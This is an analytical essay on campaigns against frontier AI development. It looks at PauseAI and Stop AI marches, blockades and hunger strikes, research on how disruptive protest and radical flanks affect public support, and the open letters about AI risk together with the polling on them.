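At the February march, Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, presented the disagreements as a strength. He told the crowd that they had come with concerns about safety, labour, democracy and art and had all reached the same conclusion, so "maybe it's time to listen". The argument is reasonable because people with different interests and backgrounds are less likely to share the same mistake. But it supports only the conclusion they share, "slow down", which doesn't specify how much, for how long or who decides.

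The practical case for a coalition is that people worried about extinction are too few to build a mass movement alone. Frieda Lurken, who co-founded both Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion, argued that campaigners can talk about present harms and possible future disasters without treating them as competing causes. The February march reached people outside the small circle that tracks every development in AI policy. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military AI had dominated the headlines that week, but the marchers whom Transformer's reporter asked about it had not been following it.

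Understanding AI argued in April 2026 that such a coalition would be hard to hold together because some of AI's critics dismiss warnings of extinction as industry hype, while some safety advocates think worries about data centres' water use are greatly exaggerated. People who defeat a data centre near their homes may also then lose interest in AI. Phil Hazelden, the programmer who disliked the speeches in February, accepted that groups with deep disagreements should sometimes work together but did not feel that the other side was cooperating.

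The two camps have also opposed each other in elections. In a North Carolina primary in March 2026, a political committee led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson helped Valerie Foushee narrowly defeat Nida Allam, whom Senator Bernie Sanders had endorsed. That month, Trazzi and other speakers in San Francisco said they were glad to have Sanders on their side.

The London marches since then offer some evidence on both arguments. PauseAI and Pull the Plug organised the February march together, but that autumn each led its own. Neither A News nor LaPresse names PauseAI among the partners in December, although both list only some of them. Pull the Plug also favours direct action, which PauseAI does not allow. But the two groups may have just divided up the work, and two marches in two weeks can reach more people than one.

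A broader coalition did not clearly bring a bigger crowd. The December march had more than 30 partner groups and a long list of grievances, and reporters put the turnout at "hundreds". The November march, mostly about extinction and loss of control, drew at least that many and perhaps 1,000. These counts are not evidence that adding causes increases turnout, but they are also too rough to show that a narrower message works better, and some November marchers may not have wanted to march again so soon.

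Trazzi has tried a different way to combine these groups, with one narrow demand that people can support for any reason. Before the March protest in San Francisco, Trazzi wanted a demand that company leaders and employees could accept, more than the largest possible crowd. Understanding AI credits this approach with attracting a wider group, because the demand avoided the technical details of a pause, on which people are likely to disagree. The campaigners would still have to settle those details if the companies ever accepted the demand.

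### Three demands

Trazzi demands a conditional pause, in which each company stops only if all the others credibly do the same. If there were only three companies and two promised to pause on these terms, neither would have to stop until the third promised too. This makes the promise easier to give, because a company gives up little until its last rival joins.

The same feature makes the promise weak, because a single refusal releases everyone else. The companies would also have to agree on what "credibly" means and how to check that nobody was secretly training a larger model. Trazzi's group wants the pause to cover Chinese developers as well, which makes both problems harder.

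An immediate moratorium would not require every company to agree. At the November march, a protester named Chris called for a halt to training larger systems until people can do it safely. Marchers who make this demand usually want governments to enforce it, and Alastair asked for a pause now along with international regulation. PauseAI favours a treaty, and in February 2026 it asked the European Union to start negotiations for a global one (PauseAI, 2026). A moratorium in one country would bind its companies whatever their rivals did, and the main objection is that companies elsewhere could continue.

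Pull the Plug demands legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence and decide on a policy. The demand suits a broad coalition because it is about who should decide, so illustrators and people who fear extinction can both ask for a say without first agreeing on a policy. But an assembly might decide to let AI development continue. Transformer points out that climate and economic campaigners have often asked for assemblies too, rarely with much success.

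Onlookers may find it hard to tell what a crowd wants. The placard "It's not too late to regulate" appeared in San Francisco in July, where the official demand was a conditional pause, and in London in December. Most Americans in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred mandatory standards to a ban, and a voter with that view could agree with the placard but reject the speeches.

### Two marches scored

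The scores below show how the marches in London on 28 February and San Francisco on 11 July might look to an onlooker, judged on Tilly's four qualities plus diversity. They run from 1 to 5, the scale that Wouters and Walgrave's coders used for Belgian television. They are judgements based on press descriptions, and another reader could reasonably differ by a point on any of them.

| Quality | London, 28 February 2026 | San Francisco, 11 July 2026 |
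|---|---|---|
| Worthiness | 4. Speakers included a lecturer who had won a lawsuit against Apple; polite group discussions followed; the march briefly stopped traffic | 3. Students, AI professionals and longtime residents took part, but Trazzi led chants of expletives against two chief executives |
| Unity | 2. Speakers raised extinction, nuclear weapons and Apple's prices, and one told the crowd that they did not agree on everything | 4. The organisers had one written demand and large shared banners, though some placards were about other complaints |
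| Numbers | 2. About 300 at the peak, a record for a British AI protest but tiny for London | 2. Between 200 and 400 |
| Commitment | 3. People marched on a chilly day and stayed to talk; one had spent hours on a flag | 2. People walked between three offices on a sunny Saturday |
| Diversity | 4. Artists, academics, climate campaigners and technology workers | 3. A mix of ages and jobs, with many from the AI field |

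The marches tie on Tilly's four original qualities, at 11 out of 20 when the scores are added and 48 out of 625 when they are multiplied. But an onlooker who thought "slow down" was a clear common message might give London 3 for unity, which would put London ahead by either method.

The individual scores, which are more informative than the totals, suggest that the San Francisco march looked more united and the London march looked worthier and more diverse. All three qualities raised citizens' support in the Belgian and American experiments, so those results don't show which march would have won over more people. A lone hunger striker would score 5 for commitment and 1 for numbers. Neither quality consistently increased support in those experiments, so a fast may impress ordinary viewers less than the striker's hardship would suggest.

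London's low score for unity may partly reflect better reporting. Transformer's reporter spent the day with the marchers and asked why they had come, which is a good way to find disagreement. The accounts from San Francisco are shorter and rely more on banners. Passers-by in both cities saw mostly banners, so they may have thought the two crowds were equally united.

Press reports and passers-by can also miss commitment. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* reports that Laiba Rehman put an astrophysics degree on hold to volunteer for PauseAI. In a crowd, she would look like any other student. Pho describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. An onlooker who noticed it might decide that the marchers didn't believe their own warnings.

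### What onlookers thought

No published poll or experiment appears to have measured what onlookers thought of these marches and hunger strikes. The surveys on AI cover policies, and the experiments on how protesters look concern other causes. The scores above therefore describe what people could have seen, and cannot show whether it changed anyone's mind.

The only direct evidence is anecdotal. In London, diners in a burger restaurant stopped eating to stare at the February march. In San Francisco, people filmed the July march from balconies and restaurant patios. People might do either out of curiosity, whatever their opinion of the march. Online popularity is somewhat better but still limited evidence of opinion. A clip of a Pull the Plug member interrupting a London AI conference got 153,000 likes on Instagram, but there was no equivalent button for people who disliked it.

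In a post that ReadWrite reproduced, the writer Garrison Lovely said that most passers-by ignored a PauseAI protest in New York in May 2024. Everyone Lovely saw engage with the protesters was supportive, and their most common objection was that disaster was inevitable. That objection concerns whether protest can work, not whether AI is dangerous. However, people who stop to talk to protesters are not typical, and a single observer could easily have missed the hostile ones. In July 2026, marchers in San Francisco carried a banner that read "AI is not inevitable".

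## Disruptive protest and violence

A few people who block a road can get more press coverage than a huge march, but the public usually likes them less for it. In April 2023 the climate group Extinction Rebellion held a march in London at least a hundred times larger than any protest by Just Stop Oil, a small British group that disrupted traffic, museums and sporting events. Just Stop Oil still got more coverage that month, according to *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026). Only 16% of the British public had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil.

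Among groups campaigning against frontier AI, Stop AI has chosen to use blockades, while PauseAI forbids them. In April 2026 someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and some people then tried to blame the wider movement. Research on other movements suggests that such acts can lower support for the people who commit them without lowering support for moderate groups or for the policy they all want.

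### The activist's dilemma

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on extreme protest actions, meaning ones that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking highways and vandalising property. The movements included animal rights and opposition to Donald Trump and to abortion. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme. In five of the six they also supported its cause less, largely regardless of their ideology or their earlier views on the issue.

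In the last three experiments, observers supported the movement less because they judged the extreme action immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement and identified with it less. In Wouters's studies of television news, diverse and well-behaved crowds also gained public support through viewers' identification with them. But extreme actions can raise awareness and put pressure on institutions, which a movement may need as much as it needs approval.

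AI campaigners are especially tempted to seek attention because many people agree with them but few rank AI among the most important issues. Disruption seems to affect such rankings. Political scientist Clara Vandeweerdt showed some people a news article about a disruptive climate protest, either a motorway blockade in Denmark or the interruption of a televised snooker match in Britain. These readers were 10 to 19 percent more likely than other people to name climate change as a major issue, according to the University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025). But people who read about activists blocking a road to oppose new motorways became slightly more likely to support the motorways.

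A larger British trial used 100 real news articles about disruptive environmental protests, chosen at random but weighted towards widely read ones. In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt compared 2,573 people who each read one article with 649 who read none. In these preliminary results, readers were more likely to name the environment as one of the country's top problems. Support for three environmental policies rose by 3%, from 47%, while the share of people who called themselves environmentalists fell by 5%, from 54%. Some readers may have wanted to distance themselves from the activists without changing their minds about the environment.

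Protest can also draw attention to a group without drawing attention to its demand. Just Stop Oil wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. When Berglund and colleagues asked 250 people about the group in July 2023, 83% had heard of it, but only 17 people could describe the demand reasonably accurately. The sample was not representative, but press coverage also gave the demand little attention. Only about 14% of articles that mentioned the group also mentioned oil and gas licences. The share of articles that quoted activists roughly halved between April 2022 and June 2023, as journalists turned to politicians, annoyed citizens and affected businesses.

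Even so, the group may have helped put licences on the political agenda. British press articles about licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, shortly after a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil. Coverage of the two was also correlated in later months. This doesn't prove that the protests caused the coverage of licences, since the Conservative government was making them an issue for its own reasons.

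Wide coverage multiplies whatever effect a protest has, including a bad one. A small backlash against a widely covered protest can therefore outweigh a much stronger positive effect from one that few people notice. In a hypothetical case, 2% of adults hear about a march and it wins over 5% of them, so the campaign gains 0.1% of the public. If 80% hear about a blockade and it puts off 1% of them, the campaign loses 0.8%.

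### Whether radicals help moderates

A radical flank effect is a change in support for a movement's moderate groups caused by the actions of its radical ones. Radicals may increase that support by making moderates look reasonable by comparison, or reduce it by making the whole movement look extreme.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports an experiment in which 1,116 people read about two animal rights groups. Some read that the first group held peaceful marches, while others read that it blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. In both versions, the second group held lawful demonstrations. On a scale from 1 to 7, radical tactics lowered average support for the first group from 3.94 to 2.99 and raised support for the second from 5.01 to 5.25, a gain about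 a quarter the size of the first group's loss.

A second experiment, with 1,656 people and two climate groups, had a similar result. When activists in one group damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars, support for the other, moderate group rose from 69 to 73 out of 100. People also became more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its events. Radical tactics did not change views on the broader cause in either experiment.

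The moderate group was about equally popular whether the radical group called for ending all fossil fuel use within a year or phasing out some uses over 15 years. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public judges activists more by what they do than by what they say they want.

A survey about a real campaign partly supports these results. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil members spent a week climbing gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, surveyed the same 1,415 Britons before and after the protests through the polling firm YouGov. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

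But the link was weak. Each extra point of awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth, and average awareness rose by only 0.21 points. Multiplying these figures gives an expected rise in support of about 0.02 points, a third of the actual 0.06-point rise. COP27, the United Nations climate summit, began the same week and could explain much of the rest. Social Change Lab also points out that asking about the two groups together may have made them seem more different, a weakness the experiments share.

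The largest experiment found no radical flank effect. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* used a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens to compare a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. None of the extreme actions produced a gain for a more moderate climate group. The effect may depend on the country or on how clearly people distinguish the groups. Given the French result, a moderate campaign should not count on gaining from another group's extreme protests.

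### Whether dislike spreads to the policy

The evidence on support for policies is more divided. In the French experiment, extreme actions reduced support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and more extreme actions reduced it more. *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) found no such loss in a German experiment. About 1,700 people read a news story about climate activists near the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version the activists demonstrated in a park, and in another they blocked the street next to it. Average approval of the action on an 11-point scale was 8.0 for the park demonstration and 5.9 for the blockade, but feelings about climate groups and support for the protesters' demands were about the same in both versions.

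The German sample was mostly male and more left-wing than the country as a whole, although the results were similar among conservative voters and regular car users. The blockade was also milder than some of the French actions. Damage to infrastructure may both annoy people and affect their view of a policy, even if a blocked street only annoys them.

Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes another study, by Jarren Nylund and colleagues. In the second of its two experiments, 511 Britons read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint. Those who read about the blockade supported the activists less but were more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it. Nylund suggests that climate change is so widely recognised that people support action on it even when they dislike the activists.

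| Study | Comparison | The disruptive group | Moderate groups | Policy or cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | More and less extreme protests for several causes | Lost support | | Lost support in five of six experiments |
| Simpson and colleagues | Radical and moderate tactics | Lost support | Gained support | No change |
| Social Change Lab | Before and after the M25 blockade | | Gained slightly | No clear link |
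| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Extreme protests and a control condition | Lost support | No gain | Lost support |
| Joly and colleagues | Blocked street and demonstration in a park | Approval of the action fell | No change | No change |
| Anthropocene, on Nylund's second experiment | Blockade with spray paint and peaceful rally | Lost support | | Concern rose |
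| University of Copenhagen | Article about disruption and no article | | | The specific demand lost slightly |
| Vandeweerdt | One of 100 real articles and no article | | | Gained slightly |

How damaging disruption looks depends on what it is compared with. An experiment that compares a blockade with a peaceful march ensures that people read about both. In real life the march might get almost no coverage, so a campaign that gives up blockades may get hardly any publicity. Comparing reading about disruption with reading nothing, as Vandeweerdt's studies do, is closer to the choice a campaign faces.

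Experiments also tend to miss how opponents use a protest afterwards. In May 2023 more Britons supported than opposed a ban on new oil and gas licences, but by July more opposed it than supported it. Berglund and colleagues attribute this shift mainly to the Conservative government, because Conservative voters changed their minds most and few people knew what Just Stop Oil wanted. By February 2025 opinion had returned to about its May 2023 level. Two of the three researchers had belonged to other climate groups that used civil disobedience, but the polling data came from YouGov.

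Under this explanation, the protesters may still be partly responsible. A minister attacked Labour's plan to ban new licences by calling the party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". The group's unpopularity gave the government an easy way to discredit a policy that many people had supported.

### How long the backlash lasts

In April 2023 members of the group Animal Rising went onto the track at the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race, and delayed the start. Ostarek, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Short and Long-Term Effects of Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*, found that at first, people who were aware of the protest had more negative attitudes towards animals, but that these effects had faded six months later.

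The protest's effect on people's attention also faded. Faunalytics' *The Long-Term Impact Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest* reports that after six months respondents were thinking about animal welfare no more often than before the race. The group may have kept the new members and donations that the publicity brought in. A separate poll found that attitudes to animals became more favourable over the same six months, but it was not designed to show whether the protest contributed to the change.

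If a group stages disruptions every few weeks, the backlash may never have six months to fade. Just Stop Oil kept up its protests for three years. Its loss of public favour also had consequences that outlasted any one protest, because the government cited the group to justify stricter protest laws.

### Stop AI's blockades

Stop AI demands a permanent international ban on AI development. On 22 February 2025 its members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down outside. The police said they could continue protesting on the public pavement a few feet away, but they refused to move, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*. A jury later convicted one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, of four misdemeanours. The judge dismissed one of these on free-speech grounds and sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail,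 seven of which counted as served under local rules.

The blockade brought Stop AI little of the attention that is supposed to make disruption worthwhile. About 20 members came to a press conference before the trial, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to answer their press release, according to its article *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. About 20 protesters also came to hear the sentence announced in June 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Stop AI risks becoming unpopular with the few people who have heard of it, whereas Just Stop Oil was unpopular but almost universally known.

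IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ* quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher, suggesting that people may one day see Kaufmyn as the "Rosa Parks of AI risk". A retired teacher jailed for sitting in front of a door could well attract sympathy, though suffering for a cause doesn't reliably win people over. In a third version of the story that Joly and colleagues used, a driver attacked the protesters blocking the street, and readers approved of the protest no more than they did without the attack.

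Stop AI blocks companies' doors rather than commuters' routes to work. The evidence is mixed on whether choosing such targets causes less resentment. Nylund and colleagues found that people judged activists about equally harshly whether they targeted a fossil fuel company's headquarters or a shopping centre. Social Change Lab, however, found no harm to support for climate policy after Just Stop Oil blockaded oil depots in April 2022, and suggested that this was partly because the action disrupted the public less.

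Other activists have tried direct action against OpenAI. In August 2026, police or guards removed 13 students who had occupied the company's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). Meanwhile, Stop AI has begun to protest outside San Francisco's City Hall. Kaufmyn said that legislators are the ones who need to stop the companies. Targeting politicians brings Stop AI's approach closer to PauseAI's, although Stop AI's members still have a reputation for breaking the law.

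### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The suspect in the April 2026 attack on Altman's home had a slight link to PauseAI's online forum. The attack was condemned, and some critics tried to blame the wider movement. The forum link is poor evidence that PauseAI encouraged violence, since forums attract many people whom the organisers have never met, but it gave critics a named organisation to connect with the attack.

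In December 2025 a member of Stop AI disappeared after San Francisco police warned that he might be a violent threat to OpenAI. The disappearance made national news, unlike the group's press conferences. Some Americans may therefore have first heard of Stop AI in a story about possible violence, even though its members describe their protests as non-violent.

The more serious argument against the movement is that if campaigners tell people a company may kill everyone, somebody might conclude that violence against its leaders is self-defence. At the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, Krueger said that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". Krueger was urging people to take non-violent action, but a frightened listener could remember only the remark about the gun.

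Campaigners can reply that a warning may be true even if someone reacts to it badly. AI company leaders have given similar warnings, and Kaufmyn cited Altman's remark that the worst case would be "lights out for all of us". Anyone who objects to campaigners' warnings because they think such warnings cause violence would have to object to these too. It is still reasonable to ask campaigners how lawful pressure could work, because people who feel that it can't help may be more easily drawn to violence.

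The research on radical flanks is only partly reassuring for PauseAI. Simpson and colleagues found that a moderate group gained support even when other activists threw stones at cars, but those activists belonged to a separate, named organisation. When an attacker acts alone, there is no radical group to compare the moderates with, and if the press mentions any organisation, it will probably be the one whose forum he used.

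Simpson and colleagues expected the benefit to shrink or reverse if opponents persuaded the public that moderates and radicals were the same people. They also thought moderates could gain more by openly distancing themselves from radicals. Publicly condemning radicals is one way to do so, but it may also tell people about a link they had not heard of.

No published poll appears to have measured views of AI campaigners before and after the attack. The nearest evidence is Quinnipiac's polling on AI itself, in which the share of Americans expecting more harm than good from AI hardly changed between March and September 2026. The attack therefore caused no obvious collapse in concern about AI, but people's opinion of PauseAI could have worsened a lot in those six months without changing their answer to that question.

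### How far the climate findings apply

People like a group less when it uses disruptive tactics, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AI. Studies have found it in several countries and for causes on both the left and the right. In the Australian experiment, people also opposed disruptive protesters whatever their cause, so Stop AI should expect the same response.

AI's salience could plausibly rise too, and it has more room to rise than that of climate change did. But Vandeweerdt's British trial tested articles that mainstream newspapers had already published, so its result applies only to actions that get enough news coverage to reach the public.

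The radical flank effect is much less certain to carry over to AI campaigns. Social Change Lab suggested that it may work best in large movements whose radical and moderate wings are easy to distinguish. Over 90% of the British adults surveyed had heard of Just Stop Oil by the end of its M25 protests, and Friends of the Earth was decades old. AI campaigns are young and small, and have similar names, such as PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race, so people who see a news story about one could easily blame another.

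The hunger striker Guido Reichstadter has also appeared with Stop AI, so someone who remembers his fast might connect it with the blockades. People may also imagine disruption that did not happen. In the German experiment, 23% of those who read about the demonstration in the park later said the activists had blocked the street. If bystanders expect all AI protesters to block doors, PauseAI may lose support over tactics it forbids.

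Since the public seems to notice tactics more than demands, PauseAI would probably gain more by stressing that its protests are lawful than by explaining how a pause differs from a permanent ban. It can do this without playing down its warnings. Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, which discusses a review of research on radical flanks, suggests that radical and moderate groups can both benefit from raising similar grievances.

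Public support for AI policy may be more fragile than support for climate policy. In the survey that Berglund and colleagues commissioned, 82% of Britons called climate change important, and most had heard about it for decades before protesters threw soup at a painting. Support for an AI pause depends heavily on how a poll words the question, which suggests that many people have not made up their minds and may be more likely to judge the policy by the people demanding it.

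If blockades or violence lower support for an AI policy, support for a pause will probably fall first, because it is the demand most closely identified with the protesters. Mandatory safety standards should be less vulnerable. They have broad support in both American parties, and few people would associate them with a group that wants a permanent ban.

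## Open letters and who signs them

Signing an open letter is much easier than joining a march or a blockade, because it takes a minute and breaks no law. Organisers can get thousands of people, some of them famous, to sign a single text. At least five prominent letters about frontier AI have appeared since 2023. Polls found that majorities agreed with the first three or with their demands, but there is little evidence that the letters themselves changed many minds.

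### What a list of names can show

An open letter can display Tilly's four qualities. A long list of signatures shows numbers, and the prizes and professorships beside the names show worthiness. Signers show unity by agreeing to the same text, which is easier when the text is short. Employees who sign a letter their employer dislikes show commitment, since they may be risking their careers.

Letters can also lend authority to a technical claim. Few readers can judge whether AI could escape human control, but they may believe it if Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, believes it. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, had a similar aim when it organised the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which warned of extinction. It said it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Something is common knowledge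 when people believe it and also know that others do. A researcher who had worried about extinction in private could now say so and point to hundreds of colleagues who had signed.

The list of people who signed an open letter doesn't show what share of experts signed it. A thousand experts could be most of a field or a small fraction of it, and nobody publishes the names of those who declined to sign. A survey of experts is a better guide to what they think as a whole.

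### Five letters and their demands

The Future of Life Institute published the first of the five letters in March 2023. Its signers asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of signatures at over 30,000. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released its 22-word statement. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it.

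The two letters of 2026 came from different groups. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which is about AI that does AI research. In November, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an attack on Anthropic published the day before its shares began trading.

| Letter | Demand | Length | Signers | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
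| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Several paragraphs | Over 30,000, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak | Critics said it neglected present harms |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | 22 words | Hundreds of researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Meta's leaders did not sign |
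| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until it has scientific and public backing | One sentence | Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak among others, but no leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind | Critics said it would help China |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for international work on tools to control the pace of AI | About 150 words | 1,134 employees on the first day | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it |
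| *The MisAnthropic Statement*, November 2026 | Reject Anthropic's attempt "to amass power" | Three sentences | At least 80 at first, over 1,000 within a week | Anthropic's share sale went ahead |

With few exceptions, leaders of AI companies have signed only letters that did not ask them to stop anything. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that Musk was the only AI company leader to support the pause letter, while most of them signed the extinction statement, which called for no restrictions.

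The Future of Life Institute counted 15 current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signers in *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). Of the heads of the eight developers it listed, only Peng Zhang of the Chinese firm z.AI had signed. Nine months later, 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day, according to a saved copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026). That is about 70 times as many people from roughly the same three companies.

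The milder demand probably explains much of this increase. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, credits the drafters with asking for preparations to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown. They also avoided the word "pause" and did not spell out how bad the danger might be. OpenAI's disclosure of its July security incident just a week earlier may also have changed some employees' minds.

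A mild demand also makes it less clear what the signers believe. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes comments some signers left on the website. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would still be better than a panicked reaction to a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Both count towards the total in the same way as people who want to stop immediately.

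Many people will have heard of a stronger demand than the one the employees made. CNN's report on the letter, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), began by saying that they had urged the government to slow AI down. A reader who saw only the headline would think the thousand employees who signed wanted a slowdown, which is a more powerful message for a campaign than the letter's text.

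### Objections to the letters

Some of the first critics of the 2023 letters were themselves worried about AI. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers, whose work the pause letter cited, replied within days that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and neglected what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, tried to answer this objection when the extinction statement came out. In Mobile World Live's *Tech leaders warn of AI extinction threat*, he said that governments and the industry needed to address immediate problems such as misinformation and also confront the possibility that future AI could threaten human existence. People can care about both, but the 22-word statement addressed only the threat of extinction, and the press had limited space for AI coverage.

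Other critics thought the fear itself was foolish. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that AI researchers mostly reacted to "prophecies of doom" by "face palming". LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, who had both signed. Someone relying on credentials alone would have had to choose between winners of the same prize.

A third objection is that such letters serve the companies, because talk of extinction makes their products sound immensely powerful and may encourage lawmakers to write rules that only rich firms can afford to follow. This objection fits the extinction statement much better than the pause letter. Company heads signed the statement, which required nothing of them, but almost none signed the letter, which would have delayed their next models.

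Roussel and colleagues say that most criticism of the superintelligence statement has been about whether a ban could work. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that a ban would give China an enormous advantage, and noted that the Chinese company Alibaba had announced more than $53 billion of investment toward superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, reply with a mathematical model in which each of two rival states gains by stopping if it thinks losing control of AI would be harmful enough. They concede that the conditions for this currently look limited.

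### How many people agree with the letters

Polling figures from 2023 are easy to attach to the wrong letter. The often-quoted 59% is the share who agreed with the extinction statement in a June 2023 survey of 2,407 American adults by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. In the same survey, 26% disagreed.

Rethink Priorities had found 51% support for the pause letter and 25% opposition among 2,444 adults that April. Roussel and colleagues write that about 60% supported the pause, which matches YouGov polls that found 58% to 61%. Rethink Priorities suggests that its lower figure came from more neutral wording, which told people only that "some" technology leaders had signed and added that others disagreed.

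YouGov tested three wordings, one of which mentioned that more than 1,000 people had signed and another of which included an opposing statement. Support varied by only about three points, so neither the number of signatures nor the opposing view seems to have mattered much. This is consistent with the protest experiments, in which larger crowds did not reliably win over ordinary citizens.

For the superintelligence statement, Roussel and colleagues cite a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They describe a Reuters/Ipsos poll as corroborating this, but that poll dates from May 2023, more than two years before the statement. It found that 61% of respondents thought AI threatened humanity's future, which people can believe without wanting a ban.

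People could agree with the extinction statement without being frightened. In the June survey, 68% worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. Someone who puts the chance at 1% can consistently want governments to make the risk a priority.

Rethink Priorities also asked a new sample why they disagreed with the statement, and reported the answers in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Of those who disagreed, 36% said that other problems were more important, 23.4% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, 21.6% said that AI was not a threat yet, and only 2.9% dismissed the idea as science fiction. Many also objected to the comparison with nuclear war, which was meant to convey how serious the risk was but may have put some people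 off. Several still wanted controls on AI, so their disagreement was more with the statement than with the campaign.

### Whether a letter changes minds

These figures don't measure the effect of any letter, because someone who has never heard of the pause letter can still agree with its demand when a pollster describes it.

A before-and-after comparison would be better evidence. Rethink Priorities' surveys from April and June 2023 come close to one, because the extinction statement was published between them, on 30 May. Worry hardly changed: a randomly chosen June respondent had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, where 50% would mean no difference. But the second survey began only three days after the statement, and many respondents had probably not heard of it.

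Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* describes a more direct test from April 2023, soon after the pause letter. Three hundred Americans, surveyed in groups of 50, said whether AI labs should pause for at least six months, then read or watched a news item about the dangers of AI and answered again. The share saying "yes" rose from 24% to 39%. Support for a government ban if the labs did not stop by themselves rose from 22% to 35%.

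A CNN item on Russell's case for a pause and a CNBC item on the psychologist Gary Marcus's case worked best, with 54% saying "yes" after each. One of the Fox News items lowered support. Fox's article about Hinton's fear that AI might wipe out humanity raised people's stated likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause by only 0.1 points out of 10, compared with 1.5 for the CNN item. Hinton was at least as eminent as Russell, so a famous name was not enough. But with 50 people per group, chance could explain some of these differences.

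The study probably overstates how much news coverage changes opinion. The Observatory wants people to take such risks seriously, and its summary mentions no control group. Participants who watch a professor argue for a pause and are then asked the same question again can easily guess which answer the researchers want. They also answered immediately, so the study doesn't show whether the change lasted even a week. A commenter pointed out that 74% of the survey platform's users had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Because participants saw news items rather than the letter, the study also can't show what a list of signatures adds to an argument.

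There is even less evidence about the 2026 letters. *Pacing the Frontier* came out between Quinnipiac's polls of March and September 2026, which found no rise in pessimism about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 paper, gives one possible reason why such warnings have limited effect. It expresses doubt that talking to people directly about the most extreme risks can build a mass movement, despite the publicity that the extinction statement received.

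### Why an insider might be persuasive

The warning from inside the industry that attracted the most attention was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and so knew more than most people about how they worked. Coxon also gave up a job at a company that was about to sell shares to the public.

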